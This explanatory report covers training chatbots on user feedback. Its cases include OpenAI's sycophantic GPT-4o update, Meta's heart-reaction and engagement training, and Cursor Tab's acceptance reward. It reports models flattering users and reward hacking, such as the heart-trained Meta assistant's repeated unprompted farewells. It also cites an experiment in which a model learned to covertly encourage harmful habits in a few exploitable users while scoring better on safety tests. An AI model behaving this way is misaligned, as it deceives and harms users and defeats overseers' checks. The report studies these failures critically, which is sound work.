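OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

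OpenAI did not say what the primary signal consisted of or how much weight each signal had. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the company trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and that this model proved too easy to exploit.

An invented example shows how a second signal can change which answer wins. Someone shows the model a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on quality and 0 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.8 on quality, because it still contains some useful advice, and 0.5 on approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of $w$, the totals are

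$$r_{\text{honest}} = 1.0 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{flattering}} = 0.8 + 0.5\,w$$

The flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds 0.4, so approval can decide the outcome even when it has less than half the weight of quality. The formula for the best policy under RLHF also gives the share of flattering answers after training. The table assumes that the two answers start out equally likely and that $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

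| Weight of approval | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 95% |

With an approval weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores higher, but flattery becomes three times as common as it would be without the approval signal. If the approval weight stays at 0.3 while other changes cut the weight of quality from 1 to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.60. OpenAI's account, in which several changes together weakened the primary signal, would fit either a higher weight on approval or a lower weight on quality.

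### Why the review let it through

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. Staff called one of these HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people seeking praise. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

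OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had stronger evidence of the problem than a vague feeling that something was off.

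User feedback therefore served both as a reward during training and, through the A/B test, as evidence for release. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' doubts came from a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI later said that overruling them was the wrong decision.

Public complaints, another kind of feedback, ended the release. The people who complained were not a representative sample either. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test averages could have been accurate and still a bad guide to the decision.

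Some observers suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees, and says the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention at all. By April 2025, however, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Retention could therefore have influenced which candidate the company chose, even if the engineers who trained HH were not aiming for it.

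### How firm the causal claim is

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It has published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal by training the model with and without it, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing how often each version flattered users. The Times reports more firmly that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but it provides no measurements.

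GG complicates the explanation. If the thumbs signal arrived with the April update, it cannot explain why the March version was already too flattering. At most it strengthened an existing tendency, as OpenAI's word "amplifying" implies. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was, since OpenAI's 29 April statement describes it as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

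Outside research can test whether people rate agreeable answers more highly and whether training on such ratings makes a model more agreeable. The explanation requires both to be true, but this research cannot establish what happened inside OpenAI.

### Whether people rate agreement higher

The evidence closest to OpenAI's case comes from user ratings of a competitor's chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which Claude makes moral judgements or personal decisions for them. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's judgements or sent messages it had scripted, often with signs of regret, but above average where users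 appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that make that comparison, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared AI replies directly, people were also 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. In the live chats, endorsement made people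 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds. Five hundred people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record the user's reasons, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups cannot distinguish responses that made users feel understood from responses that gave them good advice.

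More flattery does not always earn better ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), neutral or mildly affirming replies were rated higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once the flattery became obvious. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot had higher average satisfaction and trust (4.41 and 4.26) than versions designed to flatter, while a version designed to be objective scored 3.76 and 3.73. Participants' dislike of bluntness was clearer than any preference for flattery.

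But "ordinary" does not mean neutral, since the eleven leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Together, the studies suggest that ratings push a model towards warmth and agreement but penalise it when its praise becomes too obvious. This fits the public ridicule of HH better than it fits HH's success in the A/B test. The timing of a rating may also matter, since Meta found that its users' ratings reward flattery at the end of chats.

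### When training amplifies the preference

A bias in the ratings does not automatically become a bias in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief, which leaves out most of the empty praise that made HH notorious. In the notation used above, their result for the best policy is

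$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_1 - m_0\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the share afterwards. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is an answer's score, is $m_1$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ over the correcting answers, and $Z$ over all answers. In the invented example, with approval weighted at 0.5, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 62% under the formula.

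The sign of $m_1 - m_0$ determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. It becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average score. This average gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the size of the change. It is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the error before training, so training amplifies an existing tendency.

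Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement with a user's error above a correction. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated more answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, the model agreed with errors more often on those prompts and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, but in their comparison, a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

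*Who's in Charge?* tested a standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, by using it to select from up to 32 Claude replies to each of 360 prompts. The prompts were designed to draw out replies that could distort users' beliefs or make decisions for them. Selecting from more replies did not change the share of such replies by much, so the preference model neither strongly favoured nor discouraged them, whereas the raw thumbs data favoured conversations that contained them. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal.

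Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. Lambert quotes a similar remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to strangers' requests, whereas users who click a thumbs button are rating answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, replacing hired raters with users gives people more influence but also makes sycophancy worse.

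### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat bad model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, offer interested users an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had already promised to let users choose among default personalities and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

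OpenAI's promise about testing is the easiest to verify. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests of the main model. In October it added tests for emotional reliance, which it had been studying in April without using the results in release decisions. These are the company's own measurements. In an outside comparison, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

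OpenAI also introduced a choice of personalities, such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A user who wants more praise can now ask for it without changing the default for everyone.

Outsiders cannot easily check the other two main promises. OpenAI has not disclosed the weight it gives to long-term satisfaction, and the public would probably not learn of a launch that it blocked. The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

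### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users valued the warmth that OpenAI was trying to moderate. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' discussions of ChatGPT and describes some people who found its validation therapeutic and others who could no longer trust its judgement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, admirers of the older model organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that its tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable.

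OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says that these users wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. It also says that their feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A fairly small group of customers thus changed the company's plans and its later models without using a rating button. Their success was temporary and depended on OpenAI's agreement.

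On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, and the company did not say whether the 0.1% included users who had no access to it. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would stay and of failing to give "plenty of notice". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions before the deadline. A month later OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, which, according to OpenAI's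 *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, was one of the two models that the campaigners' feedback had shaped.

GPT-4o remained available through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The campaign was still active in October 2026, when users asked for the model's return during a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a long-standing supporter's proposal, published on 7 October, that OpenAI release the model's weights under a suitable licence but keep the training data and methods private. Anyone with enough computing power could then run GPT-4o, whatever OpenAI decided about its own service. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest API version on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a web-marketing site, gives 14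 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will leave the API.

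## Meta's training on emoji reactions and engagement

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, varying only the weight given to heart reactions, and tested all three on users. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison of its model with and without the thumbs signal. Another Meta team, Nie and colleagues, worked on the company's AI characters and decided against using reactions as a direct target of reinforcement learning.

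### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI's users could send a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to learn from and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in the second week, controlling for how many prompts and image requests each person made on the first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

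People who already like a product may both send more hearts and stay longer, so a model that gets more hearts will not necessarily retain more users. The link is also tiny at the rate people actually send hearts. About one message in a thousand gets one, so 10 percentage points is a hundred times the normal rate. Meta's later training raised the rate by at most 0.028 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.02% higher odds of staying if the analysis counted hearts per message. Han and colleagues did not report whether people who used the retrained assistant stayed longer.

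### Predicting hearts

The team collected a million replies from real conversations, of which 100,000 had received a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the assistant's reply. A small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the heart by minimising the average of

$$-\,s\,\log P(x,y)\;-\;(1-s)\,\log\big(1-P(x,y)\big)$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that reply $y$ in conversation $x$ gets a heart, and $s$ is 1 if it got one and 0 if it did not. This loss needs only single replies, not pairs. But it treats every reply without a heart as a failure, although most users send no heart even when they are satisfied.

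Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single answers could replace comparisons between answers. They took a public dataset of answer pairs, randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but people had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas a missing heart reaction usually means that nobody reacted.

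On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one about 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team regarded it as useful only for tone and style.

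It also sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because people rarely send a heart after an assistant refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. The team tried to filter out such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this helped little, so they left the examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### Three versions in a live test

Each version started from the same Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. During training, it wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Meta used separate prompts for helpfulness, safety and hearts. It then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

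| Weight of hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. Han and colleagues put the smaller gain between 0.7% and 18.7% and the larger one between 18.7% and 37.4%. These ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts. The larger gain is probably real, while the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

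The classifier's average score had closely tracked the rate of heart reactions across ten earlier models, but Meta had not trained those models to earn hearts. A model trained against a classifier can learn to write replies that raise the score without pleasing anyone. In this test, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than actual hearts did, but the difference was within the margins of error. The classifier therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well at these weights. Han and colleagues warn that slower signals, such as whether a user returns weeks later, are much harder to predict from a reply.

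Helpfulness and safety declined modestly. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale, which has no natural zero. The gap between scores is more informative. If Meta reports the scores on their original scale, the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means that the annotators whom the reward model imitates would prefer the version without heart training in about 56% of comparisons. At a weight of 0.1, they would prefer it in about 52%. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points at both weights. In their introduction, Han and colleagues promise more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which somewhat overstates these results.

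### More hearts and more goodbyes

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People had already sent the most hearts in these uses, so the training improved the assistant mainly for those who were already inclined to react.

The heart-trained model also began to say goodbye. Users often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original, and favoured phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish.

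This is reward hacking, and it came from misreading what users meant. Someone who sent a heart at the end of a chat was probably saying goodbye too, and didn't want more farewells in later chats. Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only at a weight of 0.3 and preferred the version at 0.1, although "bye" had nearly tripled in that version too. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, so that a farewell could be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in answer to a greeting.

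### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues had a more openly commercial goal, which was to increase how often and how much people chatted with AI characters. They measured both over a week:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in a test group and $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in the week, such as days, in which user $i$ engaged. $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, for example the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 for anyone who engaged at all and 0 for everyone else. Depth is therefore an average over active users only, and it can rise when light users leave. If five people send 20 messages each and five send 2 each, depth is 11. If the five light users stop, depth rises to 20, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so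 interpreting either measure requires the other.

A training algorithm cannot optimize these numbers directly, because Meta learns them only after many people have used a finished model for a week. Instead, the team worked in repeated rounds. In each round, they sampled recent conversations, trained reward models on annotators' rankings of replies, and used those models to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then used DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning to push the model towards replies that the annotators' reward model scored highly. They A/B tested the versions that passed internal checks, and drew on conversations with the released model for the next round.

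When the team trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's chats rather than older ones, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth was 1.6% higher.

Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed. For each of those eight, the table shows the change in engagement compared with the model then in use, with an asterisk if the change was statistically significant. It also shows the win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's.

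| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on users' chats | Win rate on internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

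Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth. In their detailed results, seven versions increased breadth and seven increased depth, but only six increased both, four of them by significant margins on both measures. That is still a good record for a product team, and the gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 are too large to be noise.

Better training does not explain all of the gains. Version 9 let characters draw pictures on request, and this feature accounted for that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 let them send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement. Before the public launch, the share of test chats in which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% with version 2 to 7.5% with version 7. Annotators had flagged and rewritten the offending replies, so this improvement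 had little to do with public users.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on users' conversations, as scored by the reward model, but only 43.7% on chats with Meta's own testers. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Milder signs of this had appeared before the launch. Reward models scored each new version above the last in 54% to 58% of comparisons, but human judges preferred it in only 50% to 53%.

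The team responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They say versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%, and it also had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 exceeded the limit too, and it succeeded. A high win rate alone is therefore a poor warning sign. A large gap between the two win rates is a better one. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any threshold is still a guess, though, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

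### Four biases in what users do

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behaviour. The most reliable ones predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message, but four biases made even these models too easy to exploit in direct reinforcement learning.

Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one. Many give it at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to score flattery highly. The assistant trained on heart reactions shows the same pattern in its farewells.

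The balance of positive and negative ratings also varies with the kind of chat, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the kind of chat, without learning which reply is better. In theory this is harmless if every reply to a message gets the same bonus, because the bonus cancels out when training compares the replies. But a reply can change the kind of chat, so if romance gets better ratings, a model could learn to steer towards it. The last bias is that the predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns, so a poor reply to a delighted user could score well.

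A model can also pick up habits that no reward encourages. When the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in its prompts, some of which its previous versions had written.

The team uses the two predictions only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning, which limits the damage from their biases. The predictions can only influence which of a few replies from existing models is chosen, and the team builds the training set once per version. Han and colleagues also chose among a few replies at a time, but they repeated the choice over roughly 10,000 steps as the model changed, so a slight preference for farewells could build up.

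### Whether the two papers conflict

Both papers describe reactions as misleading because ratings cluster at the end of chats, and both warn against relying on such ratings alone. Han and colleagues think a small weight on hearts is acceptable when helpfulness and safety have larger ones, while Nie and colleagues keep reactions out of reinforcement learning altogether. Nie and colleagues' paper is the later one, but it does not record a change of mind at Meta, since the last version it describes came out in March 2025, before Han and colleagues' paper of July 2025.

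The difference is partly due to the products. Han and colleagues worked on a general assistant whose other rewards came from annotators following Meta's guidelines, and they wanted users to influence it too. Annotators for the characters were already judging how engaging replies were, so reactions added less. Nie and colleagues preferred annotators because Meta could control what they rated and check the quality of their work.

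The failure of version 12 is weak evidence for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, although Nie and colleagues cite it as a reason to do so. The win rates that misled them came from reward models trained on annotators' rankings, and it is unclear whether user signals were also part of that version's reward. Annotators' judgements of engagement were noisy too. On pairs where three annotators agreed, one type of reward model picked their choice 67% of the time before training on such rankings and 71% afterwards. Some annotators also chatted with the characters and rated the replies to their own messages. Schulman suspects that this practice encourages sycophancy, according to the newsletter Interconnects, and his suspicion applies to these annotators as well as to users.

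Users' behaviour still influenced the process despite Meta's safeguard. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the A/B tests measured how much people chatted. Over fifteen versions, this selects for engagement even if no reaction enters reinforcement learning. Meta, rather than its users, decided that more chatting counted as progress.

### What more engagement says about users' interests

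Nie and colleagues have a reasonable case for measuring engagement. Developers can test an assistant on mathematics or code, where answers are right or wrong, but no such test exists for whether a chatbot is good company. Engagement at least reflects how millions of people choose to spend their time, and a controlled test can show whether a new model caused a change in engagement. A dull or preachy character drives people away, and Meta would see that in the figures. The paper describes the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being. It reports many measures of tone, refusals and safety, but none of whether users felt less lonely or were glad they had spent the time.

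The strongest objection is that people do not always want more of what they keep consuming. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved them, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Their model concerns a stream of items such as posts or videos, and it assumes that the platform sincerely wants to make users happy. For someone who visits, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

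$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

After each item, the user still wants more with probability $q$. While they want more, each item is worth $v$ to them on average, and $W$ is the value of whatever else they could be doing. Once they have had enough, they still go on to another item on impulse with probability $p$, and they give up $W$ for each of these extra items. Suppose that $v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

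| Change to the content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| As hard to put down as users will accept | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

A user who views six items in a visit may leave better or worse off than before, and the length of the visit doesn't show which. If the platform can only make its content harder to put down, engagement peaks where the user gains nothing. Beyond that point the user stops coming, so a team that watches only usage sees steady growth and then a sudden departure. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, reports something similar from a participant, who said that learning how characters manipulate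 people at goodbyes "has started to push me away from those platforms".

In the model, longer visits mean happier users if impulse plays no part. The user's deliberate side decides whether to visit at all, so Meta's breadth measure is better evidence of people's interests than its depth measure. By that measure, version 14, which raised breadth by 8.8%, was a more convincing success than version 13, which raised depth by 19.4% but breadth by only 2.1%. Impulse may also matter less in chat than in a video feed, because writing a message takes more effort than scrolling.

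But people's wish to return to a chatbot can also grow while their enjoyment fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Meta's characters also started, and adjusted its internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, and at no stage did people find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

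Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of one that avoided relationships. The month of use had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. A week-long test like Meta's would measure much of the early appeal but miss most of its decline.

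*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier use of AI companions predicted lower well-being later, through continued use. The effects were very small, and people who are becoming unhappy may turn to chatbots more, so this study is weaker evidence than Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial.

Rewarding a model for conversation length can encourage worse things than warmth. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied logs from people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. It found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it lasted more than 50% longer. These users are far from typical, and people already absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to hear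 such claims. But a model that predicts whether a user will send another message could not distinguish this kind of absorption from a good conversation.

A model trained on user feedback can behave well on average while harming a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations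 worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed those users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. But it does show a weakness in Meta's tests. If a model harmed 2% of its users while pleasing them, the average number of hearts or messages would rise or stay the same. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand real conversations with Claude, which is too rare to show up in an overall engagement figure. Meta's separate safety reward may not help much either, since the company trained it on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a lonely user asking for reassurance isn't trying to get a harmful answer.

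Critics of engagement still have to say what should replace it. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for users' well-being, acknowledges that an assistant can become paternalistic and that people resist heavy-handed guidance. A company that trained its characters to send people back to their friends would overrule some users who know what they want. It would also give itself more power, since it would have to define well-being for everyone.

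Asking users again later would leave more of that judgement to them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study changed their ratings over four weeks without anyone telling them what was good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data can help a platform work out when engagement is misleading. Meta could ask a random sample of each test group a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. This would produce too few answers to train a model on, but perhaps enough for Meta to stop a release that had passed on engagement alone.

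## Cursor's training on accepted and rejected code

Meta's character team kept predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, turns what programmers do with its suggestions directly into the reward. Its maker, the San Francisco startup Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. Code is a promising place to try this because a programmer who keeps a suggestion has to work with it afterwards, so keeping it is probably a stronger signal than sending a heart. But that signal still reflects only what the programmer noticed at the time.

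### Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers don't have to rate the suggestions, because their ordinary typing shows which ones they accepted and which they ignored.

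Wrong suggestions are distracting, so an autocomplete model also has to know when to show nothing. In 2022 the competing tool GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. It scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified example that its engineers give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

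$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, because one acceptance offsets three rejections. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better to show nothing.

Programmers supply the acceptances and rejections, but Cursor sets the reward for each and so decides how many wrong suggestions a right one is worth. If an acceptance has a reward of $a$, a rejection $-b$, and showing nothing 0, Tab maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the probability of acceptance is above $b/(a+b)$. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would set that threshold at 10%, while 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%.

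Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. Without an adjustment for size, closing an obvious bracket would get the same reward as writing a correct ten-line function, and would be much less likely to be rejected.

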